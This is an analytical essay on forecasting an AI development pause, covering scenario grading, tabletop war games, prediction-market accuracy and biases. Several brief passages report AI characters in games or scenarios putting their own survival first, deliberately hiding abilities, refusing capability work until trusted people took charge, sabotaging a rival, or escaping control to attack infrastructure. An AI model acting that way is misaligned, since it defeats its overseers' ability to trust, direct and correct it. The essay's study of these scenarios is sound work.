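The authors also scored themselves low on how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, and that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

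The committee votes 30 months after the scenario's publication, when the White House in the story is heading into an election year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the company would reach the same point after 46 months, in February 2029, a few weeks after the next president takes office. At 84%, it would do so around April 2028, in the middle of the primaries. Because election dates are fixed, different people could be voting under different pressures even if the technical forecast is right about everything except speed.

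The grading does not test the political forecast, because its qualitative part covers only 2025, before governments do much in the scenario. The events of 2026 allow an early comparison, and they differ from the scenario in several ways.

The US government acted sooner than it does in AI 2027. Its main step in the scenario's 2026 is to start quietly buying OpenBrain's services for the military, but in June 2026 the real government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5. Real AI companies were also more willing to slow down. OpenBrain's leaders think pausing alone would help China, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work without a government vote.

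The public also learned about misbehaving AI without a whistleblower. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected the July break-in and told law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Alarmed employees of AI companies then asked Washington for a slowdown that outsiders could verify and would bind every company at once. By September some leaders were asking for restraint too, whereas in the scenario only the companies that are losing ask for regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd".

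All this suggests that AI 2027 was somewhat too pessimistic about the willingness to slow down, but its scenario is a much harder test of political will than anything that has happened yet. The real pauses lasted weeks and left most work running, and no company had to shut down its best model while a Chinese rival was two months behind.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), also expected a government restriction later than it came. It predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but the US did so in late 2022. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, lists this among the scenario's misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which praises the scenario as remarkably accurate. Participants in the AI Pathways workshop were likewise surprised by how soon the reporting rule came. Three early restrictions are a small sample, and none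 of them stopped a training run at an American company. Still, a forecaster should probably not assume that the US government will wait for the kind of crisis that scenario writers imagine.

### Other routes to a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, favours a much longer halt than the one in *AI 2027*. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four paths that governments might take. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who forecast an indefinite pause.) They rate the risks of each path as low, mid or high:

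| Path | What would stop or slow frontier AI | Loss of control | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | A global moratorium, once there is the political will | Low | Low |
| US National Project | Nothing, unless the government finds its own project too dangerous | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Very little, since companies mostly regulate themselves | High | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Fear that a rival state will sabotage the work | Mid | High |

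The "off switch" is the legal and technical machinery for stopping AI development on demand. Governments would build it in advance and use it when they chose to. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher make the halt depend on political will rather than on a particular incident, such as the blackmail scandal in the AI Pathways workshop's scenario, and they leave open what would create that will.

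Their summary gives no probability for any of the four paths. They describe Light-Touch as similar to today's world but do not expect it to last, because they think governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. They argue for the halt, so its prominence in the paper does not show that they think it likely.

The slowdown in *AI 2027* resembles the US National Project scenario more than the halt. The government concentrates computing power in one project, tries to stay ahead of China and slows down only as much as it thinks its lead allows. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, AI development could be slow for years without any agreement, so a forecasting question about a treaty would resolve No even though states were slowing each other's development.

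### Five steps at 70%

A reader who wants a probability for the slowdown in *AI 2027* could estimate each step and multiply. Suppose she gives every step a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|
| An American company builds AI that outdoes human researchers | 70% |
| The AI is misaligned | 49% |
| The company's tests reveal it | 34% |
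| The public finds out | 24% |
| The committee votes to slow down | 17% |

The story seems more likely than 17% because a reader who reaches the vote has already accepted everything before it. She only judges whether the committee would slow down in that situation, and 70% is a sensible estimate of that. Each event also gives a reason for the next. The leak explains the public anger, and the anger helps explain the vote, so every added detail makes the plot more convincing, even though adding a detail can never make a story more probable. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals that the AI ends up with only about a 10% or 20% chance, although he and his coauthors had picked the ones they thought most likely.

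The calculation can also mislead in the other direction, because the number of steps is arbitrary and someone who wants a low answer can always add more. If the reader split each step in two and still gave every one 70%, she would get less than 3%. To be consistent, she would have to give each half-step about 84%.

Choosing the most likely event at every step also leaves out surprises. Lifland's example is a 3% chance each month of something extremely strange. A writer who goes month by month would leave it out every time, yet over the 30 months before the vote the chance of at least one such event is 60%. Such an event could bring a halt closer or make one impossible.

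The 17% figure is the chance of only one route to a slowdown. If there were four independent routes, each with a 17% chance, the chance of at least one leading to a slowdown would be 52.5%. Real routes are not independent, but they can be very different from each other. For example, the US government cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 because of a security report from Amazon, without a misaligned AI, leaked memo or committee vote.

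## Tabletop exercises in which players can slow AI development

AI 2027 scripts every character's actions. In a tabletop exercise, each role has its own player, and the person playing a chief executive can refuse what the person playing the President wants. The organisers still write the crisis and decide what happens when players act, so they have a lot of influence over whether anyone pauses.

### How an exercise runs

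In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes an exercise for about a dozen people with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. One person played the US President, another his chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which turned out to be not evil but put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

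Players may not know what the others want. In one game, the Western powers' AI was on humanity's side, but the other players didn't know this. They assumed the worst and were horrified whenever it announced that it was deliberately hiding its abilities. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition.

The facilitator rules on whether each player's action works. One person who had played the AI Futures Project's exercise was frustrated that creative strategies depended on the facilitator's quick, improvised rulings. Attempts to pause AI development need such rulings too. A company player can stop a training run, the President can order one stopped, or two governments can negotiate a pause. The facilitator then has to decide, for example, whether inspectors would notice a hidden data centre. Whether a pause holds may therefore depend as much on the facilitator's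 views on verification as on the players' choices.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race. Four teams typically play, representing governments such as the US and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, said attempts to shorten it further had failed.

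The game's facilitators have reviewed 43 games, played over four years and totaling almost 200 hours. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about how well they would hold. All players tried to accumulate researchers, data and computing power. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and they made the world less stable. Because facilitators decide the outcomes, this last finding may partly reflect their existing beliefs about chips.

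The review apparently doesn't report how many games ended with players halting development, or how many US–China agreements lasted to the end. It consists of lessons that facilitators drew from their own experience, and they presumably remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The 43 games therefore don't give forecasters a base rate.

### Two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have published a count either. The most useful evidence on pauses comes from a participant who played two variants of its exercise and saw opposite results.

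In the variant called Plan A, the US government is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects the real one to be. It leads an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, so the humans won easily. In the other variant, Optimal China, China is worried and competent, and finds both a catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players behaved roughly as one would expect their real counterparts to. There was no pause, and the AIs won easily.

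The participant attributed the difference to what each country could do without a deal. In Plan A, the US could have carried on and probably won the race, at some risk of losing control, so China was happy with almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China could not even get Brazil to back its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the US. In Optimal China, the US and its leading company did not care much about losing control, and China had nothing to offer them. There was also little time, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought China could have played more aggressively, and a different player might have got a deal.

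Two games provide very little evidence of how often a pause would succeed. They also can't show how likely a government is to want one, because the organisers assigned that goal to one government before play began. The choice of variants isn't neutral either, because the group wants to delay superintelligence, as Axios reported. It therefore has good reason to rehearse an American-led pause whether or not one is likely.

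### Officials facing a loss of control

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, runs a series of two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of one exercise, which began in spring 2025. The players played the cabinet-level officials who advise the President on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun taking over factories.

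In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected systems. They also favoured isolating data centres that might be compromised, whoever had launched the attack. Several things stood in their way:

- They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could switch off only those.
- Private companies build and run the systems, some of them abroad, and the government had no established way to coordinate a shutdown with them.
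- They expected emergency measures to do serious economic and social harm but couldn't estimate how much.
- They could not settle on a policy towards China until they knew who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they thought it would be very hard to do both.

The four games should not be counted as four pauses. Switching off infected robots does not stop anyone from training a frontier model, and the report does not seem to give the number of groups that recommended that. In the exercise, all the players worked for the same American president, so it could not test whether China would accept or keep an agreement. No one played an AI company, so a company pause was not a possible outcome.

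Most of the 50 players were not officials:

| Run | Current or former US officials | RAND and other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

After about a year, RAND had run 52 exercises in this format on nine scenarios, according to its researcher Rich Girven. They totalled more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out at 13 or 14 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 people took part in ten runs of one scenario, in which an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic.

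*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. The officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the government had backed, for cyberattacks. A cabinet that restricts such a model has to admit that its own project went wrong, so it may wait longer than it would with a foreign company's model.

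Other government exercises have produced less public detail. The Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full day of scenarios in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios but calls its findings preliminary. *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, in which players faced ambiguous signs that a frontier lab had lost control of its AI, and later signs that China might have reached AGI. Neither organisation seems to have published how often players chose to halt development.

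### Why 3 pauses in 10 games is not a 30% chance

If an organiser did publish a count, and players had paused in 3 games out of 10, the true rate could still lie between about 7% and 65% (a 95% confidence interval), even if the games were independent and perfectly realistic. Real exercises can also vary between runs. RAND, for example, made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion.

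More games would narrow that range, but players would still be responding to a crisis that the organisers had written into the scenario. If the crisis has a one-in-five chance of occurring by 2030, and governments would pause in 30% of such crises, it adds only 6 percentage points to the chance of a pause by then. Any remaining chance of a pause would have to come from events that the organisers left out.

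The choice of crisis also influences whether players favour a pause. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) examines a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for immediate support. Players who hear this are likely to discuss how to stay ahead, while players who hear about 26 deaths are likely to discuss what to switch off. An organiser could get a high or low pause rate from the same people by choosing between these crises.

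The players are also unusual. RAND looked for officials who had worked on AI policy or national security, or had shown an interest in AI. People who agree to spend an afternoon on an exercise about an AI disaster probably take the risk more seriously than the average cabinet member.

Compressed time makes short pauses hard to notice. If a 30-minute round covers three months, the 18-day US order against Fable 5 would last six minutes, and Anthropic's six-week delay would last 14 minutes. Players are unlikely to spend their turn on such a short pause. These exercises are therefore better suited to long halts than to the short ones that have happened.

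Players also don't bear the real consequences of their decisions, which should make pauses more common in games than in reality. Governor Mills vetoed Maine's data centre moratorium over a single project in the town of Jay, and a game about superintelligence is unlikely to include a player who represents such a town. But the lack of consequences also makes it easier to race recklessly, and games encourage people to compete, as Intelligence Rising's players do when they stockpile resources. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so a forecaster can't correct a game's pause rate by simply lowering it.

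### Do games predict real decisions?

There is some evidence that role-play works for forecasting. In a 2002 study, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared methods for predicting how six real conflicts had ended, including a pay dispute between nurses and their employer. People who played the parties reached the real decision 64% of the time. Game theorists predicted it 37% of the time, and people who read the description and used only their judgement did so 28% of the time.

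That is a large improvement, but Green's players were given roles and disputes from conflicts that had really happened. Organisers of an AI exercise have to guess the situation years ahead, and if they guess wrong, realistic behaviour by the players doesn't help much.

Military experience suggests that games can teach players what could happen, even if they don't show how likely it is. After the Second World War, Admiral Chester Nimitz recalled that officers at the US Naval War College had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that almost nothing surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. With so many versions, any one game must have gotten most of the war wrong, so his recollection doesn't show that war games predict well, though it is often taken as proof that they do.

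The same exercise can end differently when the players change. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, describes a Taiwan crisis game played once with people and once with an AI system as the US National Security Council. The people acted more aggressively early on, for example by escorting ships through a Chinese blockade, and China backed down. The AI was more cautious, and China invaded. NSI attributes the difference to the two councils' behaviour. Because each version was played only once, the difference might equally have come from chance or from how the Chinese side happened to play. Whatever the cause, one such game is not enough to estimate the probability of an invasion.

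AI players could make it affordable to run the same crisis hundreds of times. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO exercise in the Arctic that tested whether AI could play the opponent, since human experts are costly and hard to find in large numbers. War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, calls for games that work like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs for statistical analysis, and for researchers to calibrate the AI players first.

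Language models that simulate players seem to need calibration. One experiment compared them with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The models and experts made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions, and when the models simulated a team's discussion, the team members agreed with each other far too readily. Describing the members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious flaw when simulating a decision to pause, because that decision often depends on whether a few alarmed people can persuade colleagues who want to continue.

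### Questions that games suggest

Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and they do better as preparation than as forecasts. Players in the Robot Insurgency runs worried most about finding out who was behind an attack, a problem that a market price on a pause would not have revealed. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 raised the same problem in a milder form.

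A game can also produce a kind of halt that no forecaster has asked about. In one AI 2027 exercise, the Trump administration and its allies took over the leading American AI company. The company's AI then refused to work on improving capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The most common types of pause question would probably resolve No in this case, because the halt was not a company decision, a government order or a treaty requirement. Such a halt may be very unlikely, but forecasters have to think of it before they can estimate its probability.

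For a game that people play only once or twice, War on the Rocks argues, much of the value lies in how and why the players decide, which is why the discussion afterwards matters so much. Forecasters could turn those reasons into questions with a clear answer:

- If the US proposes a verified halt to frontier training before 2030, will China agree within a year?
- Will the US government have the legal power by the end of 2028 to make a company isolate a data centre within 24 hours?
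- After the next cyberattack by AI agents that kills someone, will a government publicly name the source within a week?
- Will a developer announce before 2029 that it has slowed a project because its own model would not work on it?

The China question comes directly from the contrast between two games, Plan A and Optimal China, in which the outcome depended on which government wanted the pause. Metaculus would annul the question if the US never made a proposal, so forecasters would also need to estimate how likely a proposal is. Judging by those two games, that probability may be more important than the forecast on the question itself.

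## How accurate these forecasts have been

Most forecasts of an AI pause can't be scored yet because their deadlines haven't passed. For many of the others, no dated copy survives. The nine below have both a date and a known outcome. The last column gives the Brier scores of a hypothetical forecaster who always gives a 2% chance that a company will pause or a government will regulate AI training. That figure is plausible, since in June 2026 Metaculus showed a 39.9% chance of US restrictions on compute capacity before 2050, which is about 2.2% a year at a constant rate.

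| Forecast | Date | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Always 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold trader: US legal restrictions on large training runs before 2025 | April 2023 | 17.5% | No | 0.0306 | 0.0004 |
| AI Pathways workshop: US reporting rule by 2026 | May 2023 | 15% | Yes | 0.7225 | 0.9604 |
| Metaculus: a developer pauses all large training runs before 2026 | January 2025 | 4% | No | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
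| Metaculus, bots included: reporting rule in force at the end of 2025 | November 2025 | 15% | No | 0.0225 | 0.0004 |
| Polymarket: Anthropic pauses training in October 2026 | 10 October 2026 | 40% | No | 0.1600 | 0.0004 |
| Polymarket: Fable 5 back by 1 July | 15 June 2026 | 78.5% | Yes | 0.0462 | – |
| Polymarket: Fable order withdrawn by 30 June | 16 June 2026 | 49% | Yes | 0.2601 | – |
| FutureSearch: Fable 5 back by 28 August | 20 June 2026 | 90% | Yes | 0.0100 | – |
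| Kalshi: Fable 5 back before 1 July | 23 June 2026 | 36% | No | 0.1296 | – |

Most of these outcomes are inferred from known events rather than taken from an official settlement. The first probability is the midpoint of one trader's range. The Fable forecasts have no 2% score because they were about the end of a restriction, a question nobody would routinely answer with 2%.

The five forecasts about pauses and rules have an average Brier score of 0.187, against 0.192 for the imaginary forecaster who always says 2% (lower is better). This near tie depends on counting the reporting rule of October 2023 as a Yes, which accounts for 77% of the real forecasters' total and almost all of the imaginary forecaster's. If "by 2026" meant that the rule had to be in force when 2026 began, the answer would be No, and the averages would fall to 0.047 for the real forecasters and 0.0004 for the imaginary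 one.

The result of Kalshi's contract on a company pause, which stood at 13% on Solflare in June 2026, is not yet known. A Yes would raise the two averages to 0.282 and 0.320, while a No would leave both at about 0.16.

The four Fable forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.111, better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. But they all depended on the same negotiation, so they are not four independent tests. The average also depends on the date chosen, and roughly doubles to 0.230 with Polymarket's price from 23 June instead of 15 June.

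### How many questions it would take

Suppose one forecaster always says 15% and another always says 2%. Measured by Brier score, the second forecaster gains 0.0221 on the first each time an event doesn't happen and loses 0.2379 each time one does, so one event cancels the gains from almost eleven non-events. If such events happen 5% of the time, the 2% forecaster is closer to the truth and should win in the long run, but after 20 independent questions she would still have a 26% chance of being behind.

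Calibration is even harder to establish. One of the five questions resolved Yes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72% for the true rate of Yes resolutions. Even that range assumes the questions were independent, and two of them were about the same reporting rule.

### Which moved first, the forecast or the event

The next table compares forecasts made at different times around the main events, because a forecast that changes only after the news is of little use as a warning.

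| Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule, October 2023 | 15–20% for legal restrictions before 2025 | 5%, undated | Unclear |
| Trump revokes the rule, January 2025 | 5% for a pause of all large runs (October 2024) | 2.5% (June 2025) | No visible reaction |
| Call for a superintelligence ban, October 2025 | About 4% a year for a US–China treaty | About 4% a year for a US–China limit on development | No visible reaction |
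| Veto of Maine's data-centre bill, 24 April 2026 | 85% for a moratorium somewhere in the US | 81% | Price rose before the decision, which went the other way |
| End of the Fable order, 30 June 2026 | 28% for a return by 1 July (23 June) | 65% (24 June) | Price moved six days before the event |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | 13% for any of four companies by the end of the year | 40% for Anthropic alone in October | Price followed |

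Events barely changed the forecast for a pause of all large training runs. It stood at 5% on Metaculus in October 2024, then fell to 4% in January 2025 and 2.5% in June, close to the decline that the passing of time alone would produce. By October 2025 it had reached 0.1% on Metaculus, with more than two months left in the forecast period.

The only forecast that clearly moved in the right direction ahead of an event was the Fable market, which did so a few days before an order ended, when many people were involved in the talks. No dated forecast seems to have risen shortly before a restriction or company pause began, perhaps partly because nobody had asked the right question, as with the Fable order.

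### Metaculus and expert panels on AI

Metaculus has answered far more questions about AI in general than about a pause. In early 2023 its record on AI questions looked poor. The community prediction, which is the median of users' forecasts, had an average Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions and 0.126 on all questions (lower is better). A year before the answer was known, its average on AI questions was 0.254, slightly worse than always saying 50%, although only 13 questions were old enough to count. The site's proprietary aggregate scored 0.107 on the same 13, so the users' forecasts evidently contained information that the median did not capture.

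In a defence published in May, Metaculus (2023) found that both aggregates clearly beat naive baselines on AI questions, and that users did better on numerical questions than on Yes–No questions. Metaculus thought that critics who called its Yes–No forecasts "near chance" had either sampled only a small subset of questions or treated a score of 0.207 as equivalent to a coin flip. A score of 0.207 is only slightly better than the coin-flip score of 0.25, and nearly all questions about pauses are Yes–No questions.

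Forecasters have also had difficulty with numerical questions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, reviewed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. The average score when questions closed was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site (higher is better, and anything above zero beats chance). About 70% of the predictions beat chance. The questions covered benchmarks, computing power, publications and economics. Forecasters can draw on long data series for these topics, but no such series exists for pauses.

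Expert panels have also forecast AI progress poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the 172 questions in the institute's 2022 tournament. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

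This error matters for forecasts of a pause because companies and governments have paused or restricted models mostly when the models' abilities alarmed them. People who expect slow progress will expect few such alarms. If the superforecasters underestimated progress in hacking as they did in mathematics, the probability they gave to a restriction in the 2020s was probably too low.

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen. A forecaster who always gave such events a 2% chance would have the same advantage until one happened. Taking the median of the group's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule.

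The institute found that the correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. Readers therefore can't use a good record on benchmarks in 2025 to decide whose view of the 2040s to believe.

### Prices of unlikely events

Gamblers on horse races have long paid too much for outsiders and too little for favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. If prediction markets have the same bias, an event priced at 5 cents has less than a 5% chance of happening.

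The bias is large on Kalshi. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. If that loss applied equally at every price in the range, an event priced at 5 cents would happen at most about 2% of the time. A model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities reproduced the pattern. The paper also found some evidence that the bias was shrinking.

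Polymarket's record is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades, up to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had kept it to the end, and got different answers for purchases below 10 cents depending on how they averaged:

- Per dollar spent, buyers lost 19.3%, although the confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.
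- With equal weight for every contract, they lost 6.3%.
- With equal weight for every event, they gained 4.1%.

An event on Polymarket can contain many contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Buyers of longshots tended to get worse returns in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most money. A question about an AI pause usually has one contract, or a few with different deadlines. The third average may therefore be the most relevant, and it shows no overpricing.

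In political markets, by contrast, buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost 46% per dollar spent, or 16% when each contract had equal weight, and neither confidence interval includes zero. For a contract priced at 5 cents, these losses imply a true chance of 2.7% or 4.2%, respectively. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses among traders at every level of experience.

Political prices in the middle of the range are also too close to 50%. Le (2026) found this in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which analysed 353 million trades on both exchanges up to the end of 2025. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it ended had about an 83% chance of paying out. The bias was generally stronger far from the deadline than in the final hours.

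One can correct for the squeeze by multiplying the log odds of a price by a slope that Le estimates for each subject and time to the deadline. For political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month to run, the slope is 1.73. A price of 13% has log odds of −1.90, which become −3.29 after the correction, or a chance of 3.6%. (This leaves out a second, smaller term in Le's formula.)

Kalshi's company-pause contract was at 13% before OpenAI's August pause. If that pause counts as a Yes, correcting the price with Le's slope for politics would have made the forecast worse, raising its Brier score from 0.76 to 0.93. The political slope may not be the right one, because Kalshi lists the contract under science and technology, a category for which Le has no estimate. The slope for finance would give a corrected forecast of 9.3%.

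Le also found that political contracts on Kalshi had the worst calibration of six subjects but the best Brier score, 0.119. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for separating events that happen from events that don't, and political traders did this well even though their prices were too close to 50%. For pauses, this separation may matter more than the exact percentage. Someone drafting a law would learn a lot from a market that reliably gave 15% to the restrictions that were coming and 3% to the rest.

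### What carries over to a pause

A low market price on an AI moratorium by the 2030s is probably also too high. Low prices on political events are more likely to be too high than too low, and traders have less reason to correct them when the deadline is distant, because doing so would tie up their money for years.

The size of the error doesn't carry over to questions about a pause. About 40% of the political contracts in Le's Kalshi data ended as Yes, so most of them were unlike a bet on an unprecedented treaty. Many were about elections, which have a known date and an official winner. Le left out trades below 5 cents, and some of the pause questions are in that range. Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days before closing, while the interesting prices on AI legislation date from months earlier.

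Calibration studies pool thousands of contracts so that individual errors cancel out. They can show that contracts priced at 10 cents are overpriced on average, but not whether a particular one is. The rules of a contract on pausing AI may matter more than the average bias of its exchange.

### Why these forecasts go wrong

Thin trading may reduce the accuracy of market prices less than people usually assume. The median contract in the study by Bürgi and colleagues had attracted $8,982, about a third of the money in Kalshi's company-pause contract by February 2026, and prices were still quite good predictors. The comparison makes the pause contract look slightly more actively traded than it was, because it had been open for fourteen months, while most contracts in the study closed within days. The study also excluded contracts that had attracted less than $1,000, which would rule out the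 July market on a ban of an open-source model.

Le found that political trades of more than 100 contracts on Kalshi were made at less accurate prices than trades of a single contract. The pattern was not robust on Polymarket. Still, the Kalshi result counts against the argument that a price deserves trust because traders have a lot of money at stake.

Loose wording is a bigger problem because when people disagree about what counts, the same forecast can look good under one reading and terrible under another, as with the 2023 reporting question.

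Who takes part matters most when a panel is small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI risk, the worried group's median estimate of a catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If a panel had twelve sceptics and ten worried people, its median would come from the sceptics. Replacing two of the sceptics with worried people would move the median to the worried group, which could change the published figure more than a hundredfold. For pauses, it is less obvious which way a panel of people worried about AI would err. They may overestimate the chance of a pause because they want one, or underestimate it after years of watching governments do little.

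Past frequencies are a weak guide because there are so few cases. The US has issued one order against a frontier model in just over three years, which is compatible with anything from a less than 1% chance to an 82% chance of another within a year.

Precedents can also mislead forecasters. No company paused after the open letter of 2023. In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and some people in the industry saw the two companies' training pauses as a direct result. Others would attribute the pauses to the break-in at Hugging Face. Under either explanation, a forecaster who had concluded from 2023 that open letters don't lead to pauses would have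 been likely to miss these.

People may act on a forecast in ways that affect other outcomes. A senator who reads that companies will probably pause may decide that a law is unnecessary. An accurate forecast of a company pause would then make a government restriction less likely, and a forecaster who had expected both would lose points on the restriction. Nobody has shown that this has happened with a pause market. The prices were probably too obscure to have this effect, at least until Polymarket began advertising them to investors.

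### The Manifold leak of 2023

People did react to a much smaller market in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, was about to publish a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were among those who signed it. On 20 May, ten days before publication, a Manifold user who knew about the plan opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

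Other traders had seen no sign of a statement and quickly pushed the May market down from 50% to 10%. Then people who knew more began to buy Yes, and the price hovered around 50%. At least one of them had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date. A few agreed not to push the price above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply, and some filled the comments with jokes until others suspected that the price was a joke too.

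One of the site's best traders was 95% sure that insiders were involved, but he couldn't work out the date. On 29 May he still gave the May market a 55% chance, bet on No and lost. The next morning, a signatory who had been refreshing the Center's website saw the statement go live and placed bets that raised the price from 59% to 92%. The Center announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

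Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that insider trading is bad for traders but good for everyone who wants information, because it "should only increase accuracy". The Manifold market partly supports him. A price of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, whereas the uninformed price of 10% would have scored 0.81 (lower is better). Outsiders who followed the buying in all three markets could also infer that a statement was coming by June or July.

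But the insiders also kept the May price far below the level their knowledge justified, because they earned more that way. A trader who keeps losing to insiders may well leave, and the market then has fewer people to correct its ordinary mistakes. Leaks can also do harm outside the market. The Center asked the market's creator to delete it, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued afterwards that an early leak could have come before the organisation had a press release and weakened the statement. A reader with a legal background added that organisations respond to leaks by sharing less with their own people. If AI companies did the same, forecasters would have less information.

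Each view seems right at a different time. Insiders do most to make a price accurate just before the announcement, when they have no time left to profit from hiding what they know, but a policymaker preparing for a pause needs the information months earlier. Outsiders also can't easily tell an informed purchase from one based on a rumour, as was clear from the argument over the Fable price of 24 June.

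### AI forecasters

By the summer of 2026, some of the traders were AI systems. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose system had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference. Trading profits can also come from speed or from exploiting badly priced sports bets, neither of which requires skill at judging politics.

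He also asked two systems whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong together, particularly since they had much the same public evidence.

AI forecasting systems have done less well in tests run by organisations that don't sell them. Metaculus compared teams of its Pro Forecasters and the best bots on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. The Pros won in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the wins could have been chance. Their lead was larger in the last quarter than in the first, and in May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot on the site's leaderboard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, against 0.101 for the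 best AI model (lower is better).

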